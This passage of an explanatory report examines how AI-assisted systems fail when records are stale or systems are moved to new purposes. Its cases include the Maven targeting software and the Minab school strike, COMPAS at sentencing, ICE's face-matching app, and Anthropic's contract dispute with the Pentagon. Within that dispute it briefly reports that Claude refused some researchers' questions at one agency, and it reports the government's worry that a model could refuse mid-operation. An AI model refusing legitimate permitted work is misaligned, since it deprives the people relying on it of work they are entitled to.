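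The best-established facts concern the site, because commercial satellites photographed it for years. The school had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post analyzed the images in *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer, and found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that builders added separate entrances by early 2016. The images show a play area by 2017, and brightly painted walls and a football pitch in 2018.

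The evidence that American forces carried out the strike is also strong, although the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for the Post said it appeared to show a Tomahawk hitting a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). President Trump has said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces may have led to the incident, but he has also cast doubt on the images of missile fragments.

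In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding.

Almost everything known about what happened in the targeting process comes from anonymous officials. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had announced a command investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. The general submitted his findings in April. In October, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation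 was continuing. On 22 November, nearly three weeks after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news report drawing on The Atlantic, still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed.

A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give its report on the Iran school strike to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was unfinished.

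### How the old classification survived

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has an identifying number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises earlier reporting by other outlets, says an automated replacement is years behind schedule.

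Officials told Bloomberg that the Minab site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the entry. In March, before these details came out, the Post's sources had disagreed about what the United States believed it was hitting. One said the building was listed as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

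The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old images. If that is right, the images dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there. Their age therefore cannot fully explain the error, and the age of the classification mattered more. Either nobody looked closely at the images, or those who did took the existing label for granted.

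The war plan left little time to find such errors. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days of the collapse of negotiations with Iran. They did much of this work in Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in past conflicts, but officials said much of this work now took several minutes. The Minab site still had its old classification when it was entered into Maven, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

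A proposed target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Officials familiar with the investigation said that confidence in the military classification stayed high at each stage. Several reviews give good protection only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose four people each have a 60% chance of noticing that a site has changed when they examine fresh images. If their mistakes are independent, all four will miss the change about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). If all four take the classification from the same outdated record, they will miss it every time, and a fifth reviewer who does the same adds no protection. Even a lawyer who applies the law correctly can approve a strike on a school if the record still lists it as a naval base.

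After a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce civilian harm. Their checks included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target and assessing who was likely to be there. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 staff, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, which officials attributed both to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such a review was routine but not mandatory. It is unclear whether it would have exposed the error, but it would at least have given someone a reason to look beyond the site's classification.

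CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". This is hard to reconcile with the account that reviewers remained confident throughout. Both accounts could be true if the commanders knew the records were old but assumed they were still correct, or if the warnings never reached the people who reviewed individual sites. The unpublished report may settle the matter. American doctrine also provides for a separate, optional vetting step that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

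The military had reason to expect this kind of failure. The Decoder notes that some target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. It also notes that in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the target database.

### The dispute over Maven's part

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from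 the contract.

Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported their view that analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. The site was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, so no AI system needed to find it. A former senior defence official made a similar point to the Post and warned against assuming that Maven was involved in the mistake.

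Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers. That is plausible for software set up to compare old and new images. But by his own account, human reviewers normally sent a site for that kind of analysis only after they noticed an anomaly. He also calls the changes at the site subtle, which is hard to reconcile with a new wall, separate entrances and a painted playground.

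Both sides accept that people maintained the record and that it was wrong. Those who say Maven was involved argue that it moved the wrong record through the process faster and that some users believed it was checking the data. Their argument relies on unnamed officials, and nobody has published logs showing what the users saw or did. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, which would be consistent with either account.

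If the officials are right, some of Maven's users thought the software was checking for stale intelligence, while its supplier considered that the customer's job. A provider can foresee this misunderstanding, because people who see more than 150 data sources combined on one screen may well assume that something has checked them against one another. A contract clause will not correct this assumption, because the analysts are unlikely to have read the contract. They would have seen a notice beside each recommendation that the software had not checked the age of the intelligence.

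### Changes since the strike

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven software. The Yeshiva World, summarising that report, says that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian or military use. The military has also added more publicly available information to the targeting process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

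These changes, particularly the use of public information, address the right weakness. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so a check against such sources could have contradicted the military record. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, so an analyst may see its warning and reject a target while the wrong entry remains for the next person who consults it elsewhere.

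There is very little evidence of how well the new checks work. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the checks had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot judge how well the software works without knowing how many targets it examined, how many of its warnings were false and how many errors it missed. The Pentagon could run the new version on the February target list, using the records as they stood at the time, and publish whether it flags the school. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence could cause another such strike.

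The military may also have been slow to use what it learned. CNN's sources said Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, although the material could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. The Pentagon also had not asked the DIA for the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official disputed the criticism and said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

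### Truncated contracts and edited photographs

In the Minab case, the software could read the record, but the record was wrong. In other cases, the data are current, but the system receives them in a form it cannot use properly. In 2025, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, wrote a tool that used a large language model to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. ProPublica reported that the tool gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or roughly 2,500 words.

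That might be all of a short contract, but with a long one the model could be judging a medical service without having received the pages that described it. The tool presented both judgements in the same form, so a reader of the list could not tell which contracts the model had received in full. ProPublica also found that the tool had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth a tiny fraction of that. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had since cancelled, though this does not prove that the tool's output decided each case. The engineer told ProPublica that he would never recommend that anyone simply run his code and act on its output.

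A newer model would not have solved the truncation problem, because it would not have received the missing pages either. The tool could have compared each document's length with the length of the text it passed to the model, and given no verdict when the two differed. It could also have split long contracts into parts, if someone had tested whether the model could combine them correctly.

Face-recognition searches have the same fault. The software converts a face into a set of numbers and looks for the closest sets in a database of photographs. It can nearly always return a list of candidates, because some face in the database will be closest to whatever the user submits. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), by Clare Garvie of Georgetown University's law school, describes American police departments that allowed searches with artists' sketches, and officers who edited photographs before searching,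 for example by pasting in another person's features. In a 2017 New York case, detectives had a poor image of a man suspected of stealing beer. They thought he resembled the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead and arrested one of the men on the resulting list.

These practices are several years old, and both the software and police rules have changed since. But when the search uses Harrelson's face instead of the suspect's, more accurate software will only be more reliable at finding people who look like Harrelson. The numbers the software computes from a sketch depend on the witness's memory and the artist's drawing, and some of the numbers it computes from an edited photograph describe someone else's mouth or eyes.

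Software can detect and reject most sketches. A skilful edit is harder to catch, so a police department also needs a rule against adding or replacing facial features. It needs to keep the original image with the search record so that a supervisor can compare it with the image used in the search.

### Expiry dates, visible age and refusal

The simplest control on old records is an expiry date, after which someone must verify the record again before anyone relies on it. The right interval depends on how quickly the facts change and how many wrong records the user can tolerate. Suppose that a share *h* of sites of a certain type changes use each year. The chance that a record last verified *t* years ago is now wrong is:

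1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

If *h* is 1%, that chance is about 7% after seven years. A list of 1,000 such records would contain about 68 wrong ones. To keep the chance below a limit *e*, the maximum age is:

*t* = ln(1 − *e*) / ln(1 − *h*)

A limit of 2% gives two years, and a limit of 0.1% gives 36 days. The 1% rate is invented, but an agency could estimate its own by checking a random sample of old records. If 21 out of 300 seven-year-old records were wrong, the yearly rate would be about 1%. The agency should estimate the rate separately for each type of site, because a rented office changes use more often than a harbour.

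Someone has to examine new evidence before renewing a record's verification date. Otherwise, a reviewer could open the Minab entry, see "naval facility" and click to confirm it, making an old mistake look newly verified. Each record should carry two dates, one for the latest evidence and one for the last time a person assessed what the evidence showed. If the New York Times account is right, a system that tracked only the image date would have made the school's classification seem more recent than it was.

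The interface should show these dates beside the recommendation. Software often displays only the time it produced an output, which can make old data look new. A target list produced this morning may contain a classification from 2013. When an output draws on many inputs, the most useful figure is the age of the oldest input that could change the result. The sepsis alert could show, along with the time of the score, that the pulse reading is ten minutes old and the blood count is eleven hours old.

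Showing a record's date still leaves the decision to someone in a hurry. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders were warned that intelligence was old and went ahead anyway. Where a wrong record could kill people, the software should withhold the recommendation until someone verifies the record. Verification takes time, and some valid targets will drop out of the plan. Withholding recommendations also gives users a reason to evade the control by copying coordinates into another program.

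An emergency exception can reduce that temptation. It should require a named officer to give a reason and consult at least one source other than the expired record. Someone outside the operation should count the exceptions afterwards. If officers used them for half the entries on a list, either the expiry periods were too short or the plan left too little time for verification.

### Independent sources, retesting and corrections

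An expiry date cannot catch a record that was wrong from the start or became wrong before that date. To find these errors, the deployer needs to compare the record with a source that has a different origin. Two military databases that copied the same old assessment will agree even if that assessment is wrong. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing records with public services such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person for review.

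Public sources also contain errors. A map may omit a new school or show one that has closed, and an enemy could add false entries to protect a base. When sources conflict, the software should therefore suspend the target and flag it for review, but not remove it permanently. If the map shows no school, the software should not treat that as confirmation that none exists.

Models need an expiry date, and the deployer should retest them on a schedule and after each update. The retest needs two sets of cases. One stays the same from year to year, so that if accuracy drops after an update, the update is the likely cause. The other consists of recent cases with confirmed outcomes, because a fixed set from 2023 does not reflect later changes in patients or thieves. A change in the data feed should also trigger a retest. If a laboratory starts reporting a blood value in different units, accuracy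 can drop suddenly and sharply even though the model is unchanged.

A named person or office must be responsible for correcting errors once they are found. Every entry in the American target database already has a responsible agency, but the Post's source could say only that responsibility for Minab probably lay with either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA. The source added that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the staff. The analyst who spotted the changes in 2019 recorded them in the tool at hand, where the observation stayed for almost seven years.

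A working correction process would have let that analyst mark the entry itself as disputed. The mark would have suspended the site as a target immediately, before anyone decided who was right. The owner of the entry would then have had a fixed period to review new images and either correct the classification or justify keeping it. If the owner missed the deadline, the suspension would have continued and the case would have gone to a superior. Any correction would also have had to reach every program that held a copy of the entry, including Maven.

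## Moving a system to a new purpose

A model's output can mislead someone who uses it to decide a different question, as with the fraud score in a mortgage application, even if the model is up to date and every record behind it is correct. An organisation that moves a system to a new purpose usually cites the old test results as proof that the system works. Those results depended on how common the predicted outcome was, how serious an error was, who read the output and what could be done about a mistake, and all of these may be different in the new use.

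### Why the evidence does not carry over

The base rate is the share of cases that are truly positive. Suppose a model flags 90% of positive cases (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of negative cases unflagged (its specificity). The table shows the results when an organisation runs it on 10,000 people in two populations.

| | 10% are positive | 0.1% are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 1,000 | 10 |
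| Correct flags | 900 | 9 |
| Negative cases | 9,000 | 9,990 |
| False flags | 450 | about 500 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 1.8% |

The software is identical in both columns. In the first, two flags out of three are right. In the second, about 55 flags are wrong for each one that is right. With *b* as the base rate, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*))

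For 67% of its flags to be correct again in the second population, the model could make only 4 or 5 false flags among the 9,990 negative cases, a specificity of about 99.95%. By the rule of three, showing that would take more than 6,600 negative cases with no false flags. If a vendor reports 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the buyer also needs the base rate in the new population to work out what share of flags will be correct. Accuracy can also change with the population, as it did for the sepsis model.

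Even if the positive predictive value stayed the same, the new use might need a higher one. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false flag and *M* the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting on a flag is worthwhile when the chance *p* that it is correct satisfies:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a phone call costs the bank €5 and a missed fraud costs it €900, the bank should phone whenever the chance of fraud is above about 0.6%, so the 8% positive predictive value of its alerts is more than enough. If the bank used the same alerts to close accounts, and a wrongful closure cost an honest customer €2,000, the chance of fraud would have to exceed 69% to justify a closure.

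The formula doesn't account for users' experience or how easily errors can be corrected. A fraud analyst sees the outcomes every day, so she knows that most alerts are false, but a loan officer who gets the same score in an applicant's file lacks that experience. A customer can clear up a blocked payment in one phone call, whereas an applicant who is refused a loan may never learn that a fraud score played a part.

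### COMPAS at sentencing

COMPAS is a program that American corrections departments use to estimate a person's risk of reoffending, based on their criminal record and an interview. The company Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it to help officials decide on treatment, supervision and parole. In Wisconsin, judges also received its risk scores in the reports that the corrections department writes before sentencing.

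Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors linked the car to a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS bar charts that put him at high risk of reoffending. It also contained a warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison an offender or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited the assessment in calling Loomis a high risk to the community and ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

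In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It accepted the trial judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. It also held that a court may consider the score, for example when setting the conditions of probation, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score may not be the determining factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must explain which other factors support the sentence, and any report that contains the scores must carry written warnings:

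- The developer treats the method as a trade secret, so the court cannot see how the program weighs each factor.
- The scores rest on group data and identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately classes minority offenders as high-risk.
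- Its developer designed it for the corrections department's decisions and not for sentencing.

Changing a system's purpose affects more than its accuracy. A poor work record raises a person's COMPAS risk score. A supervision officer may respond by arranging job training, but a judge may treat the same fact as a reason for more prison time. A sentence is also hard to undo, whereas an officer can revise a supervision plan after a few months.

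It is doubtful that the warnings work. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* objected that they tell judges to be sceptical without telling them how much to discount the score. The most direct test is an experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021), in which 878 Americans who had served on juries considered 50 past cases with known outcomes. They saw the program's predictions with or without the Wisconsin warnings. The warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Simplifying the warnings' language made no real difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were.

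The participants were lay people deciding on bail, so the result may not hold for judges passing sentence. But Loomis's report contained a caution against using the scores this way, and the judge cited them anyway. If a court doesn't want judges to use a score for a particular decision, leaving the score out of the report is more reliable than adding warnings.

### Mobile Fortify and street stops

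At US airports, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) photographs travellers and compares each face with a small gallery of passport and visa photographs of the people due on the same flight. If the comparison fails, an officer checks the traveller's passport. In 2025, CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that connects to the same matching service. Officers point it at people they have stopped on the street.

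An error rate measured at an airport gate is not a reliable guide to the error rate on the street, where there is no passenger list and the app has to search far more photographs. Suppose the chance that two different people wrongly match is one in a million (an invented figure). For a person who is in none of the photographs, the chance of at least one false match is about 0.03% with 300 photographs and 63% with a million. Developers can set a stricter threshold for larger searches, but the app will then miss more true matches, especially when people are photographed outdoors without posing.

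Officials nonetheless gave the match a great deal of weight. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the news site 404 Media in October 2025 that ICE had described an apparent match to the committee as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said ICE had also told the committee that an officer could disregard a birth certificate if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen. The Department of Homeland Security has defended the app as lawful and said that its matching threshold is deliberately high.

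A face match only links a person to a record. The record is a reliable guide to whether that person is in the country lawfully only if it is complete and current, and someone who became a citizen after the photograph was taken may still be listed as a foreigner. The match can also be wrong. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that officers had scanned one woman in Oregon twice and received two different names, at least one of which must have been false. One case does not establish an error rate, but it shows that officers should not treat every match as definitive. Face matches have already led to wrongful arrests in police work.

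In January 2026, the department's public inventory of its AI systems listed Mobile Fortify as a "high-impact" system deployed at both agencies. ICE reported in the inventory that it was still developing its monitoring and had not finished an assessment of the app's effects. Federal guidance calls for that assessment before an agency deploys a high-impact system, although it gave agencies until April 2026 to comply. ICE had been using the app for its new purpose since May 2025, months before it had evidence to support that use.

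### Project Maven, from labels to targets

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that could find objects in drone video, because American drones were recording more than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the basic output as a yellow box that a computer-vision model draws around a possible target in a video feed. An analyst can check the result by looking at the picture.

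The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built on top of such models, now does much more. CSIS describes how a user can select a detected target, have an algorithm rank the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, compare them by distance, fuel and time, and order the strike, all in one program. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* lists three core functions: generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage. Pentagon policy still requires people to select the targets. But the software now affects which targets they consider first, even though detecting a lorry is weak evidence on whether anyone should bomb it.

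The 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi shows how large that step is. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* to describe an attack near al-Baghdadi's compound in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not establish who was in it.

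Maven's earlier accuracy figures measured only how well it identified objects. For the newer functions, officials mostly report speed and volume. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as saying that Maven helped the military hit 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. CSIS asserts that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its strongest figure is about staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The smaller cell also leaves far fewer people who might notice that a target is wrong. None of these figures gives the rate of wrong targets, which a test of the new purpose would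 have to measure.

### What the Airwars study can establish

Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from military action, and the news site The Intercept published Shabibi's investigation in November 2026. It compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when, according to Manson, the military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

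| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. If the ratios represent about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, chance alone would produce a gap that wide roughly a quarter of the time.

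The study cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a policy change. About three months into Donald Trump's first term, his administration declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The Nation's *Death From Above* explains that a target previously had to belong to the militant group al-Shabab and pose a threat to the United States. After the declaration, membership was enough, and fewer agencies had to vet an attack. Bot Mutiny adds that the old rules had required near certainty that no civilian would be harmed, that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and that the military made more use of contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without the software. The looser rules also took effect about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period covers both policies.

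At least one death in the second period has a documented human cause. In April 2018, a drone strike killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes an inquiry which found that task force members, some of them inexperienced, had mistaken the woman and child for a man while watching live video.

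The number of deaths is also disputed. US Africa Command, which runs the operations, long maintained that its strikes in Somalia had killed no civilians (*AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). By early 2020 it had acknowledged two civilian casualties, that same mother and child, from more than a decade of operations, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars relies on outside reports of strikes that the military may not confirm, and its figures are minimums.

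Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concedes that other factors contributed to the rise in deaths. He claims more firmly that no evidence supports the assertion by Maven's advocates that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair criticism of the advocates, who ought to supply the evidence. But the Somali figures do not refute their assertion, because deaths might have risen further without Maven. A Palantir spokesperson, replying to the investigation, called the technology critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. The article contains no response from the Pentagon.

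The Pentagon could answer the question from its own records if they identify which strikes used Maven. Analysts could then compare strikes with and without it in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. Even plotting the existing counts by month would help. A jump in spring 2017 would suggest that the policy was the cause, while a jump after December would suggest something else was.

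### Authorising each purpose separately

In all three cases, an organisation had permission to use a system for one purpose and then used it for another. Authorisation should therefore be tied to a purpose instead of a product. Whoever proposes a new use should write a new statement of use, estimate the base rate in the new population, work out how often a flag must be right to justify the new action, and test the system on cases from the new setting. Someone who does not benefit from the expansion should decide whether to approve it. Any approval should include a remedy for anyone the system wrongly flags.

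A change of purpose is hard to spot when a system like Maven gains one function at a time, because no single update looks like a new purpose. A workable rule is to review the system whenever a change lets an output lead to an action that it could not lead to before. Under that rule, the Pentagon would have had to test Maven again when a label on a video frame could first put a building on a strike list. New users or a new population should also trigger a review. Rules that apply only to a category of product can miss such changes. States at a United Nations conference in November 2026 were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny notes that Maven, for example, would fall outside the working definition, which requires one system both to select and to strike a target.

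Organisations can build some limits into the software. The bank's scoring service can reject requests from the loan system. A corrections department can leave the risk charts out of reports for judges. A face-matching app can be restricted to searching a passenger list. A determined user can still copy a score by hand, but that takes a deliberate act, so people are less likely to start using a system for a new purpose without realising it. Asking users to select a purpose before each search is a weaker control because they can select any purpose that lets the search proceed, though an odd pattern may later show up in the log.

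Article 25 of the EU AI Act gives deployers a legal reason to notice a change of purpose. An organisation that changes the intended purpose of a system, making it high-risk when it was not before, becomes its provider. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but exempts detecting financial fraud. If the bank turned its fraud score into a credit score, it would take on a provider's duties once the Act's high-risk rules apply, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The employee who screened CVs with Copilot could bring the same duties on their company.

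The original supplier then stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new provider and hand over the information it needs, unless it clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. This gives suppliers a good reason to state their limits. Moving a system from one high-risk use to another can also transfer the provider role, because the Act counts a change to the assessed purpose as a substantial modification. Moving a system between two uses outside the high-risk list has no effect under Article 25, however different the uses are. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have applied to Maven even in Europe.

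### Contract limits and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also restrict purposes by contract. The American company Anthropic makes the Claude models, which have supplied the language functions in the Maven Smart System. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to CSIS. During contract talks in early 2026, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop those restrictions and allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to keep the company's products out of military contracts.

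The Pentagon holds that the law sets the limits and a supplier should not add its own. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes Hegseth's Senate testimony: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave a practical reason on television in November, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the department's other suppliers are largely weapons developers (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The restrictions he described are broader than the two over which the talks reportedly failed. In court, the government also argued that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

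Anthropic holds that it may decline to supply its models for those two uses, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has stressed that a system would have to be very reliable before it was used in decisions to kill. The company argues in its appeal that the ruling against it gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In a brief supporting Anthropic, seventeen former national security officials warn that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

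Each side is partly right. An unelected company is a poor judge of which military operations a country should undertake, and a commander needs to know before an operation begins whether the software will work. But "any lawful use" restricts very little. Lyngaas explains that the law holds commanders responsible for targeting decisions without expressly limiting where they may use AI, and that a 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them. A supplier also knows better than its customer what it has tested, so it makes sense for the supplier to state which uses its evidence does not support, and for the government to produce its own evidence before adopting those uses. Both should settle this before deployment, because a refusal in the middle of an operation is the outcome each has most reason to avoid.

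Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have stopped Maven's move into targeting, because a person still approves each strike. Accounts of Claude's role differ. Defense One describes Claude as an interface that helps other components work together and does not itself recommend targets, but sources told Lyngaas that tools like Claude had flagged potential targets for commanders.

The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. In August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one of them as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was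 reasonable. The majority found that it was, because Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms. The dissenting judge read the statute as requiring hostile intent, but the majority did not.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the ruling, arguing that almost any contractor can in theory manipulate its product or withhold its services. Under the judgment, a supplier that insists on a limit can lose the military's business, and perhaps that of the military's contractors too, although it is not obliged to sell for every purpose. It is still unclear how widely the ban applies in practice, because by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order that Steptoe considers necessary to apply it broadly.

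On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the court does so.

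## When recommendations are followed as commands

A system used within its approved purpose can still effectively make the decisions if reviewers almost always accept its recommendations. Reviewers are formally free to override the system, but they may have little time to form their own view and may face negative consequences for disagreeing.

### Why reviewers go along

Automation bias partly explains why people follow recommendations as commands. A reviewer who has found a system right a hundred times has good reason to check it less closely, which makes her more likely to miss an error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore check a better model less attentively, although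 it also leaves fewer errors to catch.

Time pressure limits what a reviewer can check, and in extreme cases it leaves too little time for a real review. In ninety seconds she can read the recommendation and perhaps one record, but not the whole file.

Fear of blame can stop even a reviewer who has seen the problem. Suppose she expects a penalty *A* if she agrees with a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, and a penalty *D* if she overrides one that turns out to be right. She may also pay a cost *C* for any override, such as a long form or a missed performance target. If *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, overriding it is in her own interest only when:

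*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *D* + *C*

which gives *p* > (*D* + *C*) / (*A* + *D*).

Suppose a decision-maker faces penalty *D* for wrongly overriding a recommendation, penalty *A* for wrongly following one, and an added burden *C* whenever she overrides. If *D* equals *A* and *C* is zero, she overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If *D* is four times *A*, she waits until she is 80% sure it is wrong. If *C* is then half of *A*, the threshold rises to 90%, and if *C* equals *A*, she gains nothing by overriding even when she is certain. Harm to the patient or applicant affects this calculation only if the organisation builds it into the penalties.

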